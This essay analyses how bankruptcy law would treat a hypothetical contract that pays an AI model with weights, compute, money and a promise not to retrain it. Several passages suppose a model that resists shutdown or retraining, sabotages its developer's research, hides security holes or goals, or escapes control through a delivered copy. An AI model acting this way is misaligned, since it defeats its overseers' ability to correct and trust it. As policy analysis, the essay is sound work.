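Limits on retraining would probably be the hardest to obtain. Developers depend on retraining to correct a model's faults, and one commenter on Nardo's proposal objected that giving a model the right to refuse changes would undermine nearly every method of controlling it. Salib and Goldstein worry instead that, while a trade can leave both sides richer, a promise not to delete or reprogram a model mostly burdens humans. The more generous the promise, the more humans gain by breaking it, and an AI system can work that out. Anthropic has not made such a promise. Its 2025 announcement describes training as one way to deal with a model's aversion to being shut down.

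## Which terms of an AI-benefiting arrangement would survive

One contract could include most of these benefits. Suppose that in January 2027 a developer signs an agreement with a human rights-holder who acts for the sake of one of its models. It has seven terms:

- a license to run the model, with a copy of the weights that the developer delivers at signing
- a promise to keep the developer's own copy of the weights
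- computing time for the model, worth $200,000 a year for ten years
- $10 million, payable in 2030 if the model has cooperated until then
- $2 million, which the developer pays to an independent trustee at signing
- a promise not to retrain the model
- notice and an interview before the developer retires the model

In return, the rights-holder promises to keep its copy secure, run it only for agreed purposes, and send the developer a yearly assessment of the model's cooperation. The model isn't a party to the contract and has no obligations under it. In December 2027, before any computing time is due, the developer files for Chapter 11 and rejects the contract.

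Morgan Lewis wrote in June 2026 that there had been almost no bankruptcy cases about AI assets. The results below are therefore predictions based on decided cases about software, hair salons, pipelines and medicines. They assume that unsecured creditors receive 5 cents on the dollar, and they are not discounted for late payment.

| Term | Granted or owed | Likely result of rejection | Confidence |
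|---|---|---|---|
| License and delivered copy | Granted | The rights-holder keeps both | High |
| Developer's own copy | Mostly owed | A small damages claim | Moderate |
| Computing time | Owed | A $2 million claim that pays about $100,000 | High |
| $10 million in 2030 | Owed | A claim that pays about $500,000 at most | High |
| $2 million in trust | Already transferred | The money stays in the trust | High |
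| No retraining | Disputed | The promise may survive, but a court probably won't order the developer to keep it | Low |
| Notice and interview | Owed | Little or nothing | High |

These ratings cover only rejection. The copy and the trust money could still be lost in other ways, especially if the estate can show that the developer transferred them for too little in return.

### The terms with fairly clear answers

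The license and the copy closely resemble the rights in *Mission*. The rights-holder already has the file and can run it on other machines without the developer's help. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that after rejection a licensee can "continue to do whatever the license authorizes".

The estate might try to recover the file under the Code's turnover rules, which make people hand over the estate's property. The software company Inslaw ran into the limits of those rules after it went bankrupt in 1985. The Justice Department had copies of Inslaw's PROMIS program on its computers and claimed the right to use an enhanced version without paying more. *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* quotes a court as explaining that a debtor can't use turnover to "demand assets whose title is in dispute". The rights-holder has a stronger position than the Department did, because the contract plainly gave it the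 copy.

A more serious objection is that the developer could license only what it had. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies adapt someone else's model or train on data with restrictive licenses. If the developer had no right to pass the weights on, their real owner could object even without a bankruptcy.

The $2 million is safe from rejection because the developer has already paid it. But any interest the developer kept passes to the estate. If the trust must return the money when the model misbehaves, creditors will have a reason to look for misbehavior. The trust could also fail, because a private trust normally needs a beneficiary who can enforce it, and an AI system can't go to court. The money would then usually return to whoever provided it, which here means the estate. Many states allow trusts for a purpose rather than a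 person, though often only for a limited time. Naming a human or a charity as a backup beneficiary would reduce the risk.

The computing time is different because the developer would have to supply chips, electricity and staff every year. Chafetz and colleagues distinguish a right that the holder can use alone from access to a system that a vendor operates, and computing time is clearly access. Ten years of computing at $200,000 a year gives the rights-holder a $2 million claim. At 5 cents on the dollar, that claim pays $100,000, enough for six months of computing. The rights-holder could compare itself to the law firm with the leased photocopier, but the firm had a particular machine in its office.

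The size of this claim depends on the contract's wording. Suppose the contract had promised a fixed number of chip-hours each year, and the court expected their annual cost to start at $200,000 and fall by 20 percent a year. Ten years of computing would then cost about $893,000, and the claim would pay only about $45,000.

The rights-holder could argue that the $10 million debt does not exist until the model has cooperated through 2030, so the developer must pay it in full after the bankruptcy. Sanofi made a similar argument about its royalties and lost. A court might also reduce the claim because the condition is uncertain. If the court thought the model had a 60 percent chance of meeting the condition, it could value the claim at $6 million, and the rights-holder would receive $300,000 at five cents on the dollar.

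Notice and an interview both require the developer's staff to act, so rejection ends those duties too. The rights-holder might argue that it needs the notice to make good use of the license, but Kayatta suggested such an exception only for promises not to do something. The loss is small because the rights-holder can interview its own copy. A buyer of the business might also agree to an interview because it costs so little.

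### The promises not to retrain and not to delete

The promise not to retrain resembles a promise not to compete, because the developer keeps it by not doing something. Courts have decided more cases about such promises since *Mission*, and most of those decisions help the rights-holder.

EllDan, which ran Fantastic Sams hair salons in Minnesota, wanted to reject its seven franchise agreements and keep cutting hair in the same places under a new name. The agreements prohibited it from running a haircare business within five miles of its salons for two years. In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), Judge Kesha Tanabe allowed the rejection but held, citing *Mission*, that it did not automatically extinguish this restriction. She did not decide whether the restriction was enforceable under state law, which would require one of the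 companies to bring a separate lawsuit.

A Texas court went further in 2022, according to Lathrop GPM's *Texas Bankruptcy Court Allows Franchisor to Seek Enforcement of Nondisclosure and Nondisparagement*. James Lager, a former Pirtek franchisee, had threatened to publish an exposé of the company, then agreed in a settlement not to disparage it or disclose certain information. He broke the settlement agreement, filed for bankruptcy just before an arbitration, and rejected the agreement. The court relied on *Mission* to hold that Pirtek's rights survived the rejection.

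In 2024 a Michigan auto repair shop rejected its franchise agreement but still had to honor its promises about competition and confidentiality. ABI reports that Judge Joel Applebaum thought money could not replace an injunction, because the injunction protected the franchisor's trademarks, confidential information and customer goodwill. As in the older cases, the right to an injunction was therefore not a "claim". He also held that the separate confidentiality agreement was not executory, because its remedy was an injunction. That holding is questionable, since whether a contract is executory normally depends on what each side still has to do, whatever the remedy.

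The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois took the opposite view in a 2019 case involving Joseph Roberts, a heating and cooling repairman. Roberts admitted that he was probably violating his promise not to compete with the franchisor Aire Serv. The contract set damages at 104 times his company's largest weekly license fee if Aire Serv could not get an injunction. The court refused a preliminary injunction and treated Aire Serv's rights as a claim to be pursued alongside those of other creditors. The case did not involve rejection, because Aire Serv had ended the franchise before the bankruptcy, but an AI developer could make the same argument.

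In *Nine Point*, Judge Walrath of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware distinguished Caliber's exclusive rights from promises not to compete, which she thought were typically "most valuable when the contract is breached". This distinction helps the rights-holder, who likewise needs a promise not to retrain most when the developer has lost interest in the agreement. Enforcing that promise also would not make the developer resume dealing with the rights-holder, since the developer could run the model unchanged, retire it or train a new one from scratch.

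But the rights-holder would have trouble explaining what an injunction would protect. The franchisors had brands and customers to lose, but retraining the developer's copy cannot affect the rights-holder's copy. Kayatta's possible exception covers negative covenants that a license needs to work, and this license works whatever the developer does to its own copy. Courts also rarely order specific performance after rejection, as Riback (2019) notes.

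A judge would also consider the public interest. If the developer discovered that its model was helping people make weapons, a court would be very unlikely to forbid a fix. Even if the restriction blocked only ordinary improvements, it could make the model much less valuable to a buyer. Walrath allowed Nine Point to sell its assets free of Caliber's rights partly because money could compensate Caliber. She relied on Third Circuit decisions that treated airline travel vouchers and pilots' seniority rights the same way.

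A court would therefore most likely hold that rejection did not extinguish the promise, decline to enforce it by injunction, and leave the rights-holder with damages that nobody knows how to calculate. The rights-holder would have a better chance with a narrow promise about a retired model that the developer had no need to change.

The developer's promise to keep its own copy combines two duties. Storing and protecting the file is performance that the developer can stop. Not deleting it is closer to a promise not to compete, and it costs so little that it would hardly interfere with a reorganization. But the delivered copy weakens the rights-holder's case for an injunction. If the developer had the only copy, no payment could make up for deleting it, and a court might well issue an injunction. Because the rights-holder already has another copy, deletion would destroy only a backup, and money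 can compensate for that loss. The estate will want to keep any weights it can sell, so the risk of deletion is greatest for old models that nobody wants to buy.

### When the developer runs the model

To keep the license, the rights-holder must fulfill its own promises. It can store its copy securely and write its assessments, but it can't control the developer's copy, and the $10 million depends on how that copy behaves until 2030.

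Suppose the developer shuts the model down in 2028, so it can no longer cooperate or misbehave. Since the developer caused the condition to fail, the rights-holder could reasonably ask the court to judge the model on its behavior up to the shutdown. Retraining is a harder case. If a retrained version sabotages the company's research in 2029, the estate will claim the model broke the deal, and the rights-holder will claim this is a different model.

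Past misconduct by the model could be worse for the rights-holder. For example, the developer's logs might show that the model sabotaged some experiments in mid-2027. If cooperation is only a condition of the $10 million payment, the rights-holder loses only that payment. But if the contract makes the rights-holder responsible for the model's conduct, the estate could claim that the sabotage was a material breach and use it to end the license as well.

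The contract should therefore attach the condition to the payment alone. It should identify the model by a digital fingerprint of the exact file, and end the period of cooperation if the developer shuts down, retrains or sells the model. An outside evaluator should receive the relevant logs every few months, because the estate will own the originals. Even after the developer's copy is gone, the rights-holder's copy would let people check, as Nardo proposes, that the AI system would spend the money acceptably.

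The developer might also have a reason to assume the contract if the model does most of its engineering and the developer fears the model will stop cooperating once the $10 million is gone. Paying in full might then be sensible business judgment, but only if the developer expects to survive and can afford the whole contract, including the ten years of computing time.

### Whether model weights are intellectual property

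The rights-holder can use section 365(n) only if the weights count as "intellectual property", most likely as a copyrighted work or a trade secret. Morgan Lewis sees no reason to expect bankruptcy courts to read that term more broadly than other federal courts do.

Copyright in a model's weights seems doubtful because copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that a work generated solely by a machine cannot be registered for copyright. That case did not concern weights, and engineers do choose a model's structure and training data, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A developer might compare weights to compiled software, which a machine also generates, but the comparison is weak because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, and training usually has no such text to translate.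 The human-written code that loads and runs the model is much more likely to have copyright protection.

Trade-secret law fits better. According to Baker Donelson, companies commonly protect weights as trade secrets, if they can protect them at all, and a license to weights with that protection "likely qualifies" under section 365(n). To qualify as trade secrets, the weights must be valuable partly because they are secret, and the developer must have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company that is running out of money may have cut its security staff. If the weights leaked before the bankruptcy filing, they might no longer be a trade secret, and the licensee might then lose the protection of section 365(n).

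A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer has a trade secret in them. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2022) notes that the Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property leaves out data not protected by copyright or another covered right. A rights-holder for such a model would have to rely on *Mission*, though it could easily get a copy of the published weights.

If the model is secret, the classification matters less because the rights-holder already has a copy and doesn't need section 365(n) to demand one. The section might still help if the developer sells its assets. The law firm Baker Donelson says a free-and-clear sale can't strip licensees of their section 365(n) rights. The *Crumbs* decision supports that view, but two appeals courts have allowed such sales to remove tenants who had similar protection, so the firm is probably too confident.

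Section 365(n) also limits the rights-holder, because it lets a licensee enforce an exclusivity clause but excludes any other right to specific performance. The developer could therefore argue that a rights-holder who keeps the license under that section can't get an order against retraining or deleting the model. A rights-holder who cared mainly about preventing retraining or deletion might do better if the weights were not intellectual property.

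### What the developer received in exchange

The developer signed the contract less than a year before it filed for bankruptcy, so the copy and the $2 million fall within the two-year period for fraudulent transfers. The Supreme Court described the usual target of fraudulent-transfer law as "something-for-nothing transfers", and creditors may think paying one's own software fits that description. If the developer was insolvent or short of capital at the time, whether the transfers can be undone will depend on what it received in exchange.

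Suppose the estate's experts conclude that an outside copy lowered the sale price of the weights by $1 million. Including the trust money, the developer gave up $3 million. It received assessments worth $100,000 from the rights-holder, and the model reported security holes that outside researchers would have charged $500,000 to find. The total of $600,000 is 20 percent of what the developer gave up, which is probably not reasonably equivalent value. The estate could also attack the promises of computing time and $10 million on this ground, because the avoidance rules cover obligations as well as transfers.

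The estate would try to exclude even the $500,000, arguing that the developer already owned the model and was entitled to its work. The rights-holder could fairly reply that the statutory test is what the debtor received, and that a misaligned model may have been hiding those security holes until someone offered it a reason to stop. But the rights-holder would need evidence that the offer changed the model's behavior. The experiment with Claude 3 Opus offers little support, because money made no more difference there than a chance to object.

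Another difficulty is that these deals may bring little value to the developer's creditors. Redwood Research proposes compensation for help in making future AI systems safe to deploy. Most of that benefit would go to the public and to other companies, while courts applying the avoidance rules assess value from the creditors' point of view. A contribution that helped prevent a catastrophe might be worth billions to the world but very little to the estate. The Code protects some charitable gifts from avoidance, but only gifts by individuals.

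Because value is so hard to prove, it is even more important that the developer make the transfers while it is clearly solvent. It should also record what the model provides and, at the same time, an estimate of what similar work would cost.

### Rewriting the contract

Much more of the agreement would survive if the developer did more of it at the start, because a bankrupt developer would have less left to reject. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also favors deals that people can verifiably complete soon, but so that the AI system doesn't have to trust long-term human promises.

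| Original term | Rewritten term | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| License and copy | The same, plus the software needed to run the model and permission to hire others to maintain it | It loses sole control of the weights |
| Promise to keep its own copy | A second copy in an independent archive, with storage paid in advance | Storage and much more expensive security |
| Computing time | About $1.6 million in a trust that buys computing time | Cash at signing |
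| $10 million in 2030 | $3 million in escrow and a lien on equipment for the other $7 million | Idle cash and less ability to borrow |
| No retraining | An unchanged original in the archive, while the developer may retrain its own copy | It can't recall or correct the original |
| Notice and interview | An interview at signing and every year, with the records delivered each time | Staff time |

A trust that earned 4 percent a year would need $1.62 million at the start to pay $200,000 at the end of each year for ten years. The developer would give up that cash immediately, but the rights-holder would get all ten years of computing instead of $100,000. The trust would also have to buy the computing time from someone other than the developer, or at least be free to switch to another supplier.

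Holding $3 million of the $10 million in escrow still leaves time to check whether the model cooperated. If it did, the rights-holder collects the $3 million; otherwise the money goes back to the developer or its creditors. Suppose the model cooperated and the equipment securing the remaining $7 million sells for $4 million. The $3 million shortfall is an unsecured claim worth $150,000, so the rights-holder receives $7.15 million in all. Under the original contract it would have received $500,000.

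Collateral has to be set up carefully. Caliber claimed liens for $7.1 million of services it had already provided to Nine Point and for $150 million of guaranteed future revenue. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware upheld the liens only for the past services. It required the sale to protect that $7.1 million by leaving the liens in place until Caliber was paid or an escrow was set up. But the liens did not cover Nine Point's personal property, because Caliber had not registered them in Delaware, where Nine Point was incorporated.

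The rights-holder would therefore need a written security agreement that clearly covered the future payment, and it should register the lien in the right state. Baker Donelson warns that weights may not fit the standard descriptions of collateral, so servers would be simpler to use. Existing lenders may have a first claim on the servers, though, or prohibit new liens. If the developer grants the lien only when it is already failing, the estate may be able to reverse it as a preference for one creditor over the others.

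The retraining promise is the hardest to replace. Preserving the original version does not protect the version the developer keeps using. If the AI system objects to any change in its goals, including changes to the copy in daily use, an archived original may not satisfy it.

The developer could instead transfer ownership of the weights to a trust and take back a license that does not allow retraining. The trust's ownership would then restrict retraining, in addition to the developer's promise. This could give the trust a lot of power in a bankruptcy, because under section 365(c) a debtor often can't assign a nonexclusive intellectual-property license without the owner's consent. According to Morgan Lewis, courts in the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits also prevent the debtor from assuming such a license for its own use without that consent. The First and Fifth Circuits allow it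 if the debtor doesn't plan to assign the license. A developer reorganizing in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, might therefore need the trust's permission to keep its main product. The arrangement is more realistic for a model that has already been retired, since few lenders would finance a company on those terms and few safety teams would want to ask a trust before correcting a dangerous model.

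### A copy outside the developer's control

Delivering a copy has advantages in bankruptcy, but it creates a serious safety risk because the developer can't monitor the copy, correct it or shut it down. Someone could steal it, or the rights-holder could remove its safeguards. Some of these deals are also meant for models that have admitted to hiding their goals. One fear about such a model is that it will copy itself out of its developer's control, and delivering a copy would have the same result.

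The parties could reduce the risk by separating storage from use. An archive might keep an encrypted copy in a facility with no equipment to run it, and the license might allow running the model only after an independent safety review. This would delay the benefit to the AI system, perhaps for decades. It would also make it harder to conduct the interviews and to check how the AI system wants to spend its money.

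The developer must not hold the only key. If the archive needs the developer's password or approval to open the file, the developer still owes performance, and rejection could leave the rights-holder with a file that nobody can read. A safer arrangement would divide the key among five outside organizations and let any three open the file. The developer could help choose the organizations and set the safety standard at signing, but the system should work without the developer afterward.

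Strong security also supports the legal case, because it helps show that the weights remain a trade secret. But it costs money every year, and an archive that runs short of money may go bankrupt. The file needs little storage space, so nearly all the money would go to staff, secure premises and regular testing. The developer should fund those costs in advance, and the archive's contract should name a replacement archive. If nobody can guard a copy of a particularly dangerous model, it would be better to deliver none and accept weaker protection in bankruptcy.

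### Drafting that courts refuse to enforce

Rewording a term without changing what the developer gives up is unlikely to make it survive rejection. Proskauer's *Nine Point Ruling Limits High Court Bankruptcy Contract Rule* notes that Nine Point used the language of a present grant when it "exclusively dedicate[d], grant[ed], and commit[ted]" its oil and gas interests to the contract, yet Caliber's rights still ended. In *Occidental Petroleum Corp. v. Sanchez Energy Corp*, by contrast, Occidental kept its rights because the contracts had given it real property interests. If a developer "hereby grants" ten years of computing time on its own servers, the rights-holder still can't use that time without the developer's help.

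Courts also refuse to enforce a debtor's advance agreement to give up its bankruptcy powers, as they did in Caliber's case. Walrath cited earlier Delaware decisions that struck down a waiver of the power to assume or reject a contract and a waiver of the right to file for bankruptcy. Jones Day concludes that "creative provisions" meant to stop a debtor from rejecting a contract will probably fail.

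Splitting the agreement into several contracts might help a little. Walrath treated Caliber's exclusive rights as part of the larger contract because their only purpose was to let Caliber perform it. In the Michigan case, the confidentiality agreement was a separate document, and the judge analyzed it separately. The developer could put the promise not to retrain in its own contract, with a fixed end date and an injunction as the only remedy. That would avoid the damages formula that Roberts used against Aire Serv. But the rights-holder would give up an agreed sum for a better chance at an injunction that courts may still refuse. A judge could also treat the documents as one agreement.

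Even a fair price does not protect a transfer that the developer made with actual intent to hinder its creditors. The rewritten contract is credible to an AI system partly because it moves assets beyond the reach of a future bankruptcy, and a creditor's lawyer would cite any email describing that purpose as evidence of that intent. The developer can answer that it was solvent, disclosed the arrangement to its lenders and paid for cooperation that it wanted. That answer will be much less convincing if the developer signs the contract after its lawyers have started preparing the bankruptcy.
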